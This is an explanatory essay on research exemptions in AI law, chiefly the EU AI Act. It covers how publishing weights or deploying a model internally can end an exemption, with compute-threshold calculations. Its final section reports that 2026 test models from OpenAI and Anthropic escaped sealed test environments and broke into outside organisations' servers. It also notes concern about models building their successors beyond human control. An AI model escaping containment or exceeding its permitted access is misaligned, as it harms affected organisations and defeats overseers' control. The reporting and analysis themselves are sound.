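# Research exemptions in AI rules and how exempt work reaches deployment

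## What a research exemption is and why AI rules contain them

A research exemption, or carve-out, frees research or development work from some or all of the duties of a law or policy. Patent law, chemicals law and medical device rules had such exemptions long before AI laws existed. Many AI laws now contain them, and some AI developers include similar terms in their own policies. A scientist working under an exemption can train, test or alter an AI model without the risk assessments and documentation that would be required of a company selling the same model. The trigger is the event that starts those duties or ends the exemption.

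Several terms used below come from the European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024. Its duties fall mainly on the provider. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which contains the Act's definitions, gives two ways a developer becomes a provider. Placing on the market means first making a system or model available in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use, to a user or for the maker's own use, for its intended purpose. In both cases the developer acts under its own name, whether it built the system or model itself or had someone else build it.

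The Act also separates models from systems. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (Wernick and Meding, 2026) points out that a demo on a laboratory's website may therefore already be a system. The Act sets the most duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose AI models. High-risk systems include many tools for hiring, education, credit and policing. General-purpose AI models can do a wide range of tasks, and other developers can build them into many systems.

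### Why lawmakers exempt research

The most general reason for research exemptions is freedom of science, a right under Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Under Recital 25 of the AI Act, the law should respect this freedom and should not undermine research and development. Recitals explain a law but are not binding on their own. The right also has limits. Wernick and Meding want the Act to protect researchers more than it does now, but they accept that scientific freedom should yield where research threatens health, safety or fundamental rights.

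A more practical reason is that research exposes few people to harm. A model kept on a university server is not used to screen job applicants. EU product law likewise lets a manufacturer build unsafe prototypes as long as it does not sell them. This reasoning applies whatever the researcher's motives, so it covers a company tuning a chatbot for launch as well as a linguist studying verb endings. In both cases, it no longer holds once outsiders start to rely on the result.

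Compliance is also expensive for a small team. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, document its data and design choices, and plan for backups and failures. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million, including for universities. Wernick and Meding argue that researchers lack the time, money and expertise for this. They base their argument on a reading of the law, not on measured costs, but it finds some support in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. In its recitals, legislators acknowledge a compliance burden "heavier than expected" and attribute it to delays in technical standards and national preparations. But the cost argument is about size rather than research, since it applies to a three-person start-up with no scientific ambitions and hardly at all to the research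 division of a very large company.

The last reason is specific to safety work, where people who study dangerous or defective systems often have to build them. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained language models to make biased medical judgements. One leaned towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman, another towards aggressive treatment for the young, and a third towards low doses for Asian patients. The researchers checked each bias by comparing the model's answers on pairs of cases that differed only in whether the patient had the relevant trait. Because they knew which fault they had planted, they could then test whether tools for inspecting models would find it. A rule against building models with discriminatory faults would have stopped this experiment as well as the products the rule was meant to prevent.

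Responsible developers do something similar before releasing a model. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe making copies of each candidate model with its tendency to refuse harmful requests removed, and giving external evaluators access to them. They wanted to know how useful the model would be to someone with malicious intent once the safeguards were gone. EU legislators have accepted the need for such work even where they allow almost nothing else. When they banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material in 2026, they left room for legitimate testing of whether a system complies with the ban.

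Researchers who need to build a flawed model still have to decide whether to publish it. Wang and colleagues released their biased models openly, with the data and code. Other groups can now repeat the tests, but anyone else can also download the models.

### When the research output is the product

In most sciences, turning a published result into a product takes further work. A company that wants to sell a promising compound described in a paper must still manufacture it and put it through trials. In AI, that further work can be unnecessary. A project often produces a research artifact, such as a model, a dataset, a piece of code or a demo. If the team publishes its model as open weights, meaning trained parameters that anyone can download and run, a business can deploy the same file that reviewers use to check the paper, on the day it is released.

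Wernick and Meding argue that the difficulty arose because the AI Act's drafters did not sufficiently recognise that the regulated object and the scientific output may be the same thing. The overlap is common because the major machine learning conferences encourage researchers to publish code and models with their papers. This is normal good practice, since other scientists cannot easily check a result without the code and models.

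An invented case helps to compare the rules. A university team trains a language model to study how such models learn, and publishes the weights with a paper. A company downloads the weights, trains the model further on old job applications, and sells employers a tool that ranks candidates. The tool in this form depends on the work of both, though the team has never dealt with job applicants and the company has never trained a language model from scratch.

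Switzerland has a close counterpart to the first half of that story. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of language models from three public institutions, ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The team published the weights under terms that permit commercial use, but warned against deploying the models without extensive adaptation and further testing. Xu and colleagues, who produced the 2026 successor, describe it as a foundation on which developers can build products and services. They also note that most current standards and regulations concern deployments, whereas anyone who has an open model's weights can train its safeguards away after release. The project's declared aims include both research and supply to industry, and it releases the same files for both.

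Some teams try to keep research separate from deployment with a research-only licence, which allows research use and forbids commercial use. Even so, weights released under such licences have spread well beyond the laboratories they were meant for.

### Five ways to draw an exemption

Lawmakers can define exempt work in several ways, and which way they choose matters more than the word "research" in a provision's title.

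One kind of exemption depends on the purpose of the work. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) explains that Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts a system or model that its makers built and brought into use for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A model that a laboratory builds and uses only for its own studies would qualify. Exempting work by purpose fits the argument from freedom of science well, but purposes are hard to verify and easy to describe favourably. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) notes that the provision does not clearly exclude commercial research, so a firm could arrange its work to look like science and escape the Act for a time.

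**An exemption can depend on which person or organisation does the work.** The AI Act has no exemption for universities as such, and its definition of a provider includes public bodies. It does have lighter terms for small companies. Very small firms could already meet the duty to run a quality management system in a simplified way, and the Digital Omnibus extended that option to all small and medium-sized enterprises. Wernick and Meding propose giving research institutions the same privileges as those enterprises wherever the Act applies to them. Such a rule is simple to administer, but it can exempt a risky project or burden a harmless one because of who runs it.

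Some exemptions depend on the stage of development. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development, including research aimed at developing or improving a product, until the system or model reaches the market or enters service. A bank may therefore build a credit-scoring system and test it in the laboratory without meeting the Act's requirements, as long as the system meets them by the time the bank begins to use it. This limit is difficult to apply to internal deployment, the use of a model inside the organisation that made it, because outsiders may not notice that development has turned into use.

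Some rules apply only to models above a certain size, which lawmakers often measure by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk and gives its provider further duties.

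A developer can estimate the figure before training begins. For large language models of the common "dense" type, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the European Commission (2025) gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, which are the words and fragments of words that the model reads. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Making a prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

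The larger of the two original Apertus models has 70 billion parameters and read 15 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues put the figure at 6.74 × 10²⁴, about 7% higher and well within the 30% margin of error that the Commission accepts. Both figures are more than sixty times the threshold for a general-purpose model and about two thirds of the threshold for systemic risk. So a publicly funded academic project can be too large for an exemption based on scale, depending on where lawmakers set the threshold.

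**By conditions met.** An exemption may also depend on precautions. The AI Act allows developers to test a high-risk system on real people outside the laboratory without the test counting as placing the system on the market or putting it into service, provided that the test is temporary and meets all the conditions in the relevant articles. These include a written plan and the volunteers' informed consent. This approach brings back some of the paperwork, but it suits research that carries some risk to the public, where a complete exemption would be reckless and full compliance premature.

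### Scope and trigger

The scope of an exemption is the work it covers, and the trigger is what ends it. Much of an exemption's practical effect depends on the trigger, because a broad exemption that ends at the first upload may protect less than a narrow one that continues after publication. Debates about research exemptions, however, often focus on scope, such as whether a corporate laboratory does "real" science.

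The table applies each of the five designs to the university model and the hiring tool. It describes simplified rules, not the law of any one country.

| Exemption drawn by | What it would cover | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Training the model to study how it learns | Someone adapts the model to rank job applicants |
| Who does the work | Anything the university team does | The company takes up the weights |
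| Stage | Training and testing before release | The upload, if it counts as release; otherwise the sale of the tool |
| Scale | The model while its compute is below the threshold | Further training that takes the total over the threshold |
| Conditions | A trial of the tool with consenting applicants | The trial runs past its agreed end or breaks its plan |

Some of these events are easier to see than others. A sale produces a contract, but a change of purpose may happen on a company's own computers without the university knowing. Compute can also increase gradually. The Act counts cumulative compute, and according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), this probably includes later fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues trained the large Apertus model on a further 2 trillion tokens for version 1.5, which adds about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the formula above. Training it on roughly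 7 trillion more would put it over the threshold for systemic risk.

The same event can also end one exemption without ending a neighbouring one. Putting a system into service ends the AI Act's exemption by stage, but a system put into service purely for scientific research remains within the exemption by purpose. Publication is the most contested event, because lawyers disagree about whether a university that posts model weights for free is engaged in a "commercial activity".

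When the company sells the hiring tool in the EU under its own name, it becomes the provider of a system in a high-risk field, whatever exemption the university had. Its duties include documenting data and design choices, some of which the university team made years earlier, when it did not have to record them. The Apertus teams published their training data and methods, so a company that built on their model could look them up. But Hernández-Cano and colleagues observe that developers of open-weight models usually do not release their training data and often reveal little about it beyond the number of tokens.

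## The EU AI Act's research exemptions and how publication can end them

The AI Act has two general research exemptions, Articles 2(6) and 2(8), and several narrower provisions for general-purpose models, open-source releases and tests on the public. None of them mentions publishing a model with a scientific paper. Whether a university can upload its work without taking on a provider's duties therefore depends on definitions taken from product law.

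The European Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, contained no research exemption. Wernick and Meding note that the Commission had not reviewed the Act's impact on academic research, and that legal scholars criticised the early drafts for leaving research out. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, added an exemption for purely scientific systems in its negotiating position of December 2022. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 supplied much of the wording for the other exemption, which covers work done before a system reaches the market. The final Act contains both exemptions, which overlap but end at different points.

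### The two general exemptions

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models "specifically developed" solely for scientific research and development, along with "their output". Recital 25 confirms that any other AI system remains subject to the Act even if researchers use it, so a commercial chatbot does not become exempt because a biologist summarises papers with it.

The condition that science be the "sole purpose" is stricter. Wernick and Meding read it as excluding any system that may also serve product-oriented research. This causes problems for joint projects with companies, where scientists cannot easily foresee when their work will cross from science into product development. Wernick and Meding cite an editorial by the legal scholar Michèle Finck, *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* (2025), which considers the exemption precarious in practice. Like Finck, they want the EU either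 to revise the Act or to issue an authoritative interpretation.

The Act does not define "scientific research" either. Wyber (2026) observes in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that no EU instrument currently defines research in its operative provisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a definition for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which Wyber expects could become a reference point for other legislation. Without a definition, a corporate laboratory can reasonably argue that its work is scientific research. Some commentators have accepted that a unit such as Google Health could, in certain circumstances, qualify under Article 2(6).

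Article 2(8) covers "any research, testing or development activity" before an AI system or model is placed on the market or put into service, whoever does the work and for whatever reason. Unlike Article 2(6), it does not require scientific research and development to be the sole purpose. Other EU law, such as data protection, still applies. *Balancing Innovation and Regulation* (Bizzaro and Napolitano, 2025) confuses the two provisions when it describes Article 2(8) as covering systems developed solely for research and development. That condition would exclude most of the companies Article 2(8) was meant for, since Recital 25 explicitly extends the exemption to product-oriented research.

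First use of an AI system ends the exemption in Article 2(8) but not the one in Article 2(6). Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, interprets first use to include use inside the developer's own company.

Neither exemption leaves much room for research on the practices that Article 5 prohibits, such as social scoring and some kinds of emotion recognition. The prohibitions cover using a system as well as supplying it, and breaches can bring fines of up to €35 million. A team that builds such a system purely to study it might rely on Article 2(6), but Wernick and Meding expect a narrow interpretation, because legislators put health, safety and fundamental rights first when they chose which practices to prohibit. A team that studies someone else's commercial system is in a weaker position, because that system was not developed for science and the researchers could be liable as its users.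 This is an odd result, since independent study is one way to find out what harm prohibited systems do.

### General-purpose models and open-source releases

The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) contains a further exception for models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A language model still in training is therefore not yet a general-purpose AI model in the legal sense, however capable it is. Wernick and Meding think that this exception, rather than Articles 2(6) and 2(8), governs such models, although both paragraphs refer to "AI models" without qualification.

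Recital 97 repeats the exception with the word "sole" added. Wernick and Meding read this as a separate exemption for models with systemic risk, and ask how prototyping could be part of a sole research purpose. A simpler possible reading is that the recital only restates Article 3(63) in looser words, because the sentence is about what "the definition" should cover.

Recital 109 describes a broader research exemption than any of the Act's articles contain, but recitals can only help to interpret the articles. The recital exempts people who develop or use models for scientific research from the duties for general-purpose models, without requiring that the model has stayed off the market. Taken literally, this would protect a university even after it had uploaded its model's weights.

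Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, prohibited, or subject to the transparency rules of Article 50, which apply to chatbots and deepfakes. Researchers who publish under these licences therefore get little protection, because the exceptions cover most systems that carry significant duties.

Article 53(2) gives general-purpose models a partial exemption. The provider of such a model normally has to do four things:

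- write technical documentation and keep it ready for the authorities
- give information to developers who build the model into their systems
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

An open-source provider that makes the model's weights, architecture and usage information public is exempt from the first two duties but not the other two. If the model poses systemic risk, all four apply. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a licence that restricts the model to research does not count as open-source, though a licence may include specific, safety-oriented terms that reasonably restrict dangerous uses.

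### Tests on the public

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which means temporary trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Developers of high-risk systems can run such trials under Article 60, which requires a written plan, informed consent and approval from the national market surveillance authority. In many cases, approval counts as given if the authority does not answer within 30 days. A trial may last up to six months and can be extended once for up to six more. The developer must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, such as the rejection of a job applicant.

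The alternative is a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which developers build and test systems under an authority's supervision. Under the Act as first adopted, every member state had to set up at least one by 2 August 2026, according to CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Only Article 2(8) excludes real-world testing from its exemption. A field study with a system built only for science may therefore still be exempt under Article 2(6), even if it involves members of the public. Bizzaro and Napolitano, however, hold that the research privilege ends once someone uses a system in a real environment with real data. Real data cannot be decisive by itself, since researchers train nearly all models on it. Their reading makes more sense if the privilege ends when the system begins to affect people outside the project.

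### Why an upload may end the exemption

Wernick and Meding's main argument starts from the wording of Article 2(6), which covers systems and models that their makers put into service for science but does not mention placing them on the market. Article 2(8) mentions both, so the drafters evidently knew the difference. If publishing a model counts as placing it on the market, the scientific exemption does not cover the publication. Article 2(8) and the exception in Article 3(63) do not cover it either, because both end when the model is placed on the market.

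Publication can count as placing on the market even if nobody pays, as long as the supply is part of a commercial activity. The usual aid to interpreting these terms is the Commission's *Blue Guide* (2022), its general manual on EU product rules. Wernick and Meding conclude from it that offering a download or cloud access could be enough. Recital 97 lists direct download among the ways of placing a general-purpose model on the market, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines give uploading a model to a public repository as an example.

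Some researchers would answer that uploading a model is part of research. Wernick and Meding argue that it may fall outside the core activity, because the Oxford English Dictionary defines research as systematic investigation aimed at contributing to knowledge, and one can investigate without uploading anything. The definition is a weak basis for a legal conclusion. Scientists in most fields regard checking each other's results as part of their work, and in machine learning that often requires the model. But the case does not depend on the definition, because even if publication is research, Article 2(6) mentions only putting into service.

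Companies face a related problem under Article 2(8). A corporate laboratory may publish an early version of a model at a conference while colleagues are still developing it into a product. Wernick and Meding warn that publication could bring the entire project under the Act too early, even if the company intends to comply by the time it starts selling the product.

Being outside the EU offers a laboratory little protection. The Act applies to providers anywhere in the world if they place a system or model on the EU market, and anyone in the EU can download from the usual repositories. A laboratory in Boston or Zurich therefore faces the same question as one in Tübingen. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where Wernick and Meding published their analysis, requires compliance with the AI Act in its research ethics rules.

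Losing an exemption matters only if the Act would otherwise impose duties, and it imposes none on most AI systems. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* mention an estimate, made when the Act was being drafted, that 85% of systems would remain unregulated. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the European drug industry body EFPIA holds that the high-risk rules would not govern most uses of AI in medicines research even if neither exemption applied. EFPIA has an obvious interest in that reading, but a model that predicts how a molecule folds does not fit easily into any of the Act's high-risk categories. Losing an exemption matters most to researchers who publish general-purpose models, or complete systems for fields such as hiring, education and policing.

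### Is a free upload a commercial activity?

A university's most promising defence is that posting a model is not a commercial activity. The *Blue Guide* treats commercial activity as supply in a business-related context, to be assessed case by case. Relevant factors include the regularity of supply, the kind of goods, and the supplier's intentions. Non-profit organisations can engage in commercial activity under this test, although occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists do not count.

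Wernick and Meding nevertheless favour a broad reading of "commercial" that includes professional activity in general. They point out that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, that its definition of a provider includes public authorities, and that many high-risk uses are in public administration. They argue that the Act would lose its purpose if public bodies fell outside it because they do not trade.

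That last step is weaker than it looks, because the definition of putting into service does not require commercial activity. A public authority that develops a system for its own use puts it into service, so a welfare office that built and used its own fraud detector would be a provider no matter how narrowly a court read the word "commercial". The narrow reading would mainly exempt public bodies that give away systems or models without first putting them into service themselves, most obviously universities that publish research.

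Wernick and Meding also draw on the Act's definition of deployers, those who use a system under their authority. The definition excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, but the Act has no such exclusion for providers. They infer that any professional activity by a provider is covered. However, the Act may lack this exclusion for providers because the requirement of commercial activity already excludes most hobbyists who give their work away.

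The facts of a release probably matter more than the type of institution. A doctoral student who uploads one model with one paper resembles the occasional supplier in the *Blue Guide*. The Apertus project is a harder case because its institutions release successive versions, permit commercial use and list supply to industry among their aims. According to Wernick and Meding, Finck's 2026 commentary on the Act finds the assessment especially difficult when different kinds of partner collaborate. Under Recital 103, making AI components available through open repositories should not in itself count as monetisation. But the recital concerns the open-source exemptions, and supply can be commercial without being monetised.

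Another objection to Wernick and Meding's view is based on freedom of science. Legislators who had promised to respect that freedom would arguably have mentioned academic publication if they had meant to regulate it. Wernick and Meding reply that the legislators protected science through express exemptions, which do not extend to publication. Recital 25 supports this reply, because its promise not to otherwise affect scientific research concerns systems and models "prior to being placed on the market or put into service". Still, EU courts must interpret legislation in line with the EU Charter where the wording allows. The word "commercial" leaves room for that, so a judge could protect universities by interpreting that word, without rewriting any exemption.

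Another objection is that the AI Act is product safety law, which covers finished products, and research outputs are unfinished. Bizzaro and Napolitano seem to share this view when they write that institutions must comply if they release a model "as a finished product". Wernick and Meding answer that the Act also protects fundamental rights, and that an AI system may never be finished, since the definition includes systems that adapt after deployment. The second answer proves little, because manufacturers sell plenty of software that they go on changing. A better reply is that the weights in a research repository may already be good enough to use, even if the researchers plan to keep developing the model.

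Some would welcome this result because they think research itself needs regulating. Wernick and Meding agree that researchers should not publish certain systems, but they argue that the Act is poorly suited to identifying them, since its duties depend on a product's field of use and its binding rules don't cover research ethics. The Act could therefore impose many duties on a harmless demo of an essay-marking system and none on a dangerous experiment.

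No court has ruled on any of this, and Wernick and Meding regard research organisations as an unlikely priority for enforcement. They suggest some precautions but do not treat any as secure. Researchers could publish only the weights, without a user interface, because the high-risk duties apply to systems. This would not help with general-purpose models, where the duties apply to the model. Researchers could also state that the intended purpose is scientific research, perhaps with a label such as "pre-compliant research publications", so that responsibility passes to anyone who changes the purpose. Wernick and Meding doubt that this would be enough for a general-purpose model or for any system with obvious risks. Finally, researchers could write restrictions into the licence, but they would lose the open-source exemption if the terms allowed only research.

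### The university model and the hiring tool

Suppose that the university's language model from the running example has 8 billion parameters and read 3 trillion tokens. By the Commission's approximation, its training took

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹²) = 1.44 × 10²³ FLOP.

This is just above the Commission's indicative threshold of 10²³ for a general-purpose model. The threshold is not conclusive, and the guidelines give the example of a speech transcription model that exceeds it but is not general-purpose because it performs only one narrow task. That reasoning does not apply to a language model that can write, translate and answer questions.

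While the team trains and tests the model, Article 2(8) exempts the work from the Act, and Article 3(63) excludes the model from the general-purpose category. Under Article 2(6), the team can then use the model in its own experiments or pass it directly to a partner laboratory, as long as scientific research remains the only purpose.

The readings differ on whether the upload is a commercial activity. The university has no duties if it is not, but otherwise becomes the provider of a general-purpose model. Under an open-source licence, it would then need a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. A research-only licence, though meant to keep the model within science, would increase its obligations, because the university would also have to prepare technical documentation and give information to other developers.

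The duties depend on the model's size and how it is released. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same text would have taken 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, below the threshold, and releasing its weights alone would normally create no duties on either reading. If the team added a public chat page, it would have a system rather than a model. If that page counted as being on the market, Article 50 would require it to be clear to users that they are dealing with a machine, whatever the licence.

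The company now downloads the larger model and trains it on old job applications. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 contain an indicative test for when such fine-tuning creates a new model provider, although Bizzaro and Napolitano write that the thresholds "remain undefined". Under the test, a modifier becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³ floating-point operations. A modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for its modification.

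Here a third of the original compute is 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. If the company trains once on 100,000 applications of 1,000 tokens each, it uses

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

or one ten-thousandth of the limit. The company can change the model's purpose completely without coming anywhere near becoming its provider. The compute test measures how much training someone has added, and says little about how much more harm the model can do in its new role.

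Article 2(8) also exempts the company while it is only developing the hiring tool. To test the rankings on real applicants at a cooperating employer, it would need to follow Article 60 or join a sandbox. Once it sells the tool, the company alone is responsible for the high-risk duties, because it gave the model its high-risk purpose. Bizzaro and Napolitano ask whether such a provider must check a trained model back to its origin, which they call practically impossible. The open-source exemption makes this checking even harder, because it removes the university's duty to give information to later developers.

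The gap is wider on the narrow reading of "commercial activity". On that reading, the university never placed the model on the market, and the company did not develop it, so possibly nobody is responsible for the copyright policy or training-data summary for a general-purpose model inside a commercial product. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company counts as the model's provider if it builds the model into a system on the EU market even though the original developer clearly excluded use there, but an ordinary academic release contains no such exclusion.

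### The 2026 amendment and the missing guidelines

Some of these duties do not apply yet. Those for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and EUbusiness reports that the Commission's power to enforce them followed a year later. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 in fields such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

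The amendment did not change the event that ends the Article 2(8) exemption. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the whole Act, reproduces that paragraph unchanged. The more important changes for researchers concern testing. Taylor Wessing explains that Article 60 previously allowed real-world testing only of systems that are high-risk because of their field of use, such as border control or education. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) describes wider access to real-world testing and a new Article 4a on using sensitive personal data to detect bias. *Article 60a* now allows real-world tests of AI in products such as vehicles and aircraft. The new testing rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. The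 Commission had also proposed an EU-level sandbox, which its AI Office would run from 2028.

These changes help developers who want to test a product on people before selling it, but they do not clarify whether a researcher's upload is a commercial activity.

The European Commission has promised guidance on the research exemptions but has not set a date. Its December 2025 announcement, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, lists eleven sets of guidelines for 2026, none of them on the research exemptions. In the same announcement, the Commission acknowledges requests for clarity on Articles 2(6) and 2(8), especially for pre-clinical research and the development of medicines and medical devices, and promises to make this "a priority". The emphasis on medicine suggests that the guidance may concentrate on product development and say little about conference papers.

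The Commission released draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, and published its transparency guidelines in July. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have released guidelines on the research exemptions, even in draft. For medical devices, however, Osborne Clarke describes joint guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, on how the exemptions and the real-world testing rules apply to AI devices in clinical studies.

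## Models used or tested inside the developer's own walls

Duties that begin only at public release do not cover the months when a developer has a working model but has not offered it to others. Staff may already be using the model to write code, review security or run experiments. The AI Act does not clearly address this internal deployment. In 2026, models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' computer systems, and the European Commission had to consider whether the Act gave it any power over such tests.

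### What developers do with unreleased models

Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI's staff could use six months before the public could. For more recent models, Pistillo cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In its *Frontier Risk Report* for February and March 2026, METR put the best internal models about two months ahead of the best public ones on average. That figure does not measure how long any single model stays internal, and a developer may never release some models.

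Development and use often overlap. Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional use during the later stages of the model's training. Google DeepMind built a coding agent, AlphaEvolve, on its Gemini models and used it to make training those models more efficient.

Pistillo focuses most on this last kind of use, in which models help design and train their successors. If models do a growing share of that work, their capabilities could rise very quickly, and people could lose the ability to understand, check or control the result. A risk assessment just before public release would come too late to prevent this, because the model would already have helped build the next one.

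Internal use also weakens the argument that research exposes few outsiders to harm. The argument holds for a model on a closed server, but much less for an agent that works unattended for hours with internet access and company passwords.

### Pistillo's reading of the AI Act

Internal deployment arguably falls within the EU AI Act, with a narrow exception for models made solely for scientific research. Pistillo first made this argument in a memorandum of December 2025, which Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarises. Pistillo reaches the same conclusion in the revised version of May 2026 but still calls the question open.

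Under the Act, a developer can put an AI system into service by supplying it "for own use in the Union". The Act does not define supply, but other EU product laws treat it as making something available. The Act's definition of an AI system also does not distinguish between users inside and outside the company. So a developer that gives its EU staff access to an internal system arguably puts it into service. In the running example, if the company used its hiring tool to rank its own applicants, it would be the provider of a high-risk system before selling the tool to anyone.

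Pistillo describes three other ways in which an internal system could come under the Act:

- The system could count as placed on the market, which requires a commercial activity. The EU's deforestation regulation defines that term to include use in a trader's own business.
- Staff in the EU who use the system could make the company a deployer, wherever it built the system.
- A company that runs the system abroad could come under the Act if its staff in the EU use the output, such as research results.

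The argument about the market is the least convincing. Pistillo concedes that it leaves little difference between placing on the market and putting into service. The other two arguments matter most for American developers, which might keep a model on servers in the United States while engineers in Dublin or Paris work with it. If only staff in San Francisco used the model, and none of its output reached the EU, all four arguments would fail.

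Even when the Act covers an internal system, it may impose few duties. A coding assistant is not normally a high-risk system. The duties that matter for a very capable model, such as assessing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents, belong to providers of general-purpose models. The Act applies to those models only when a provider places them on the market, not when it puts them into service. Pistillo therefore also has to show that an internal model can count as placed on the market.

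Under Recital 97, a provider's own model should count as placed on the market when the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Internal use nearly always involves a system, because a model needs an interface, computing power, access to the company's code and permission to run programs before it can help with research. Once the developer has added these and opened the system to staff, the model would be on the market in the legal sense, even though no customer had seen it. A model that engineers had not built into a working system would remain outside the Act.

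Pistillo also argues that if the Act did not cover internal general-purpose models, it could apply to a company's narrow, weaker internal systems but not to its most capable ones.

The Act's research exemptions change this result only slightly. Pistillo reads internal deployment as ending the exemption in Article 2(8), but it is unclear how this would apply to provisional snapshots, which staff use while the model is still in training.

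Article 2(6), the exemption for work done solely for science, could still cover some internal models. Pistillo borrows two tests from EU chemicals law, the scale of the work and its purpose, to separate scientific from product-oriented research. Models that researchers train with a deliberate fault, or build to study how neural networks compute, would probably qualify. Work on using a company's processors more efficiently would not, nor would an internal agent that improves the company's next commercial model.

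Pistillo accepts that both tests have problems. Some purely scientific projects are enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, so scale may be a poor guide. Purpose is hard to establish when a new learning method starts as basic science and ends up in the next product.

### The case for leaving internal models out

The opposing reading is based largely on the same provisions. Article 2(1)(a), which sets the Act's scope, refers to putting systems into service, but for general-purpose models only to placing them on the market. Since the drafters used both terms in one sentence, the difference looks deliberate. Developers can also rely on the exception for research and prototyping in Article 3(63), which arguably covers using an unreleased model to build the next one.

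Recital 97 also contains an exception, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The duties for models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

The exception helps developers, but it also supports part of Pistillo's argument. If internal use could never place a model on the market, legislators would have had no reason to exempt only some of it. The wording implies that the duties can apply when an internal process is essential to a product or affects people's rights. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also support this reading, since, according to Pistillo, their examples of placing on the market include a model used for internal processes.

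That exception would cover a model that helps staff write memos, but not one that runs part of a commercial service out of customers' sight. A model that helps build its successor is a harder case. No product depends on that work until the successor goes on sale. But if a company's engineers rely on an internal agent to write and maintain its existing products, the company could hardly call the agent inessential.

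Pistillo's case is strong for AI systems, because a definition in a binding article includes own use. It is weaker for general-purpose models, because it relies on Recital 97 to broaden the term "placing on the market" in the articles. A developer could object that a recital cannot override an article, which is Pistillo's own reason for rejecting a broad reading of Recital 109. Pistillo can reasonably reply that Recital 97 only interprets the term, but a court would still have to reconcile that reading with the exclusion in Article 3(63).

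The Act probably covers some internal models but not all. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act just because they keep it in-house.

The Commission told Tech Policy Press that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of the main training run until the model is retired (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, also covers development before a model reaches the market.

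Pistillo separates this issue from internal deployment because it concerns how far back the duties go for a model the Act already covers. A company that releases a model might have to account for how it managed the risks during training. This argument does not bring a model under the Act if the company never releases it.

### The 2026 testing incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a sealed test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its test runs. On 30 July it reported that three of its Claude models had also left a test environment and that three outside organisations had been affected.

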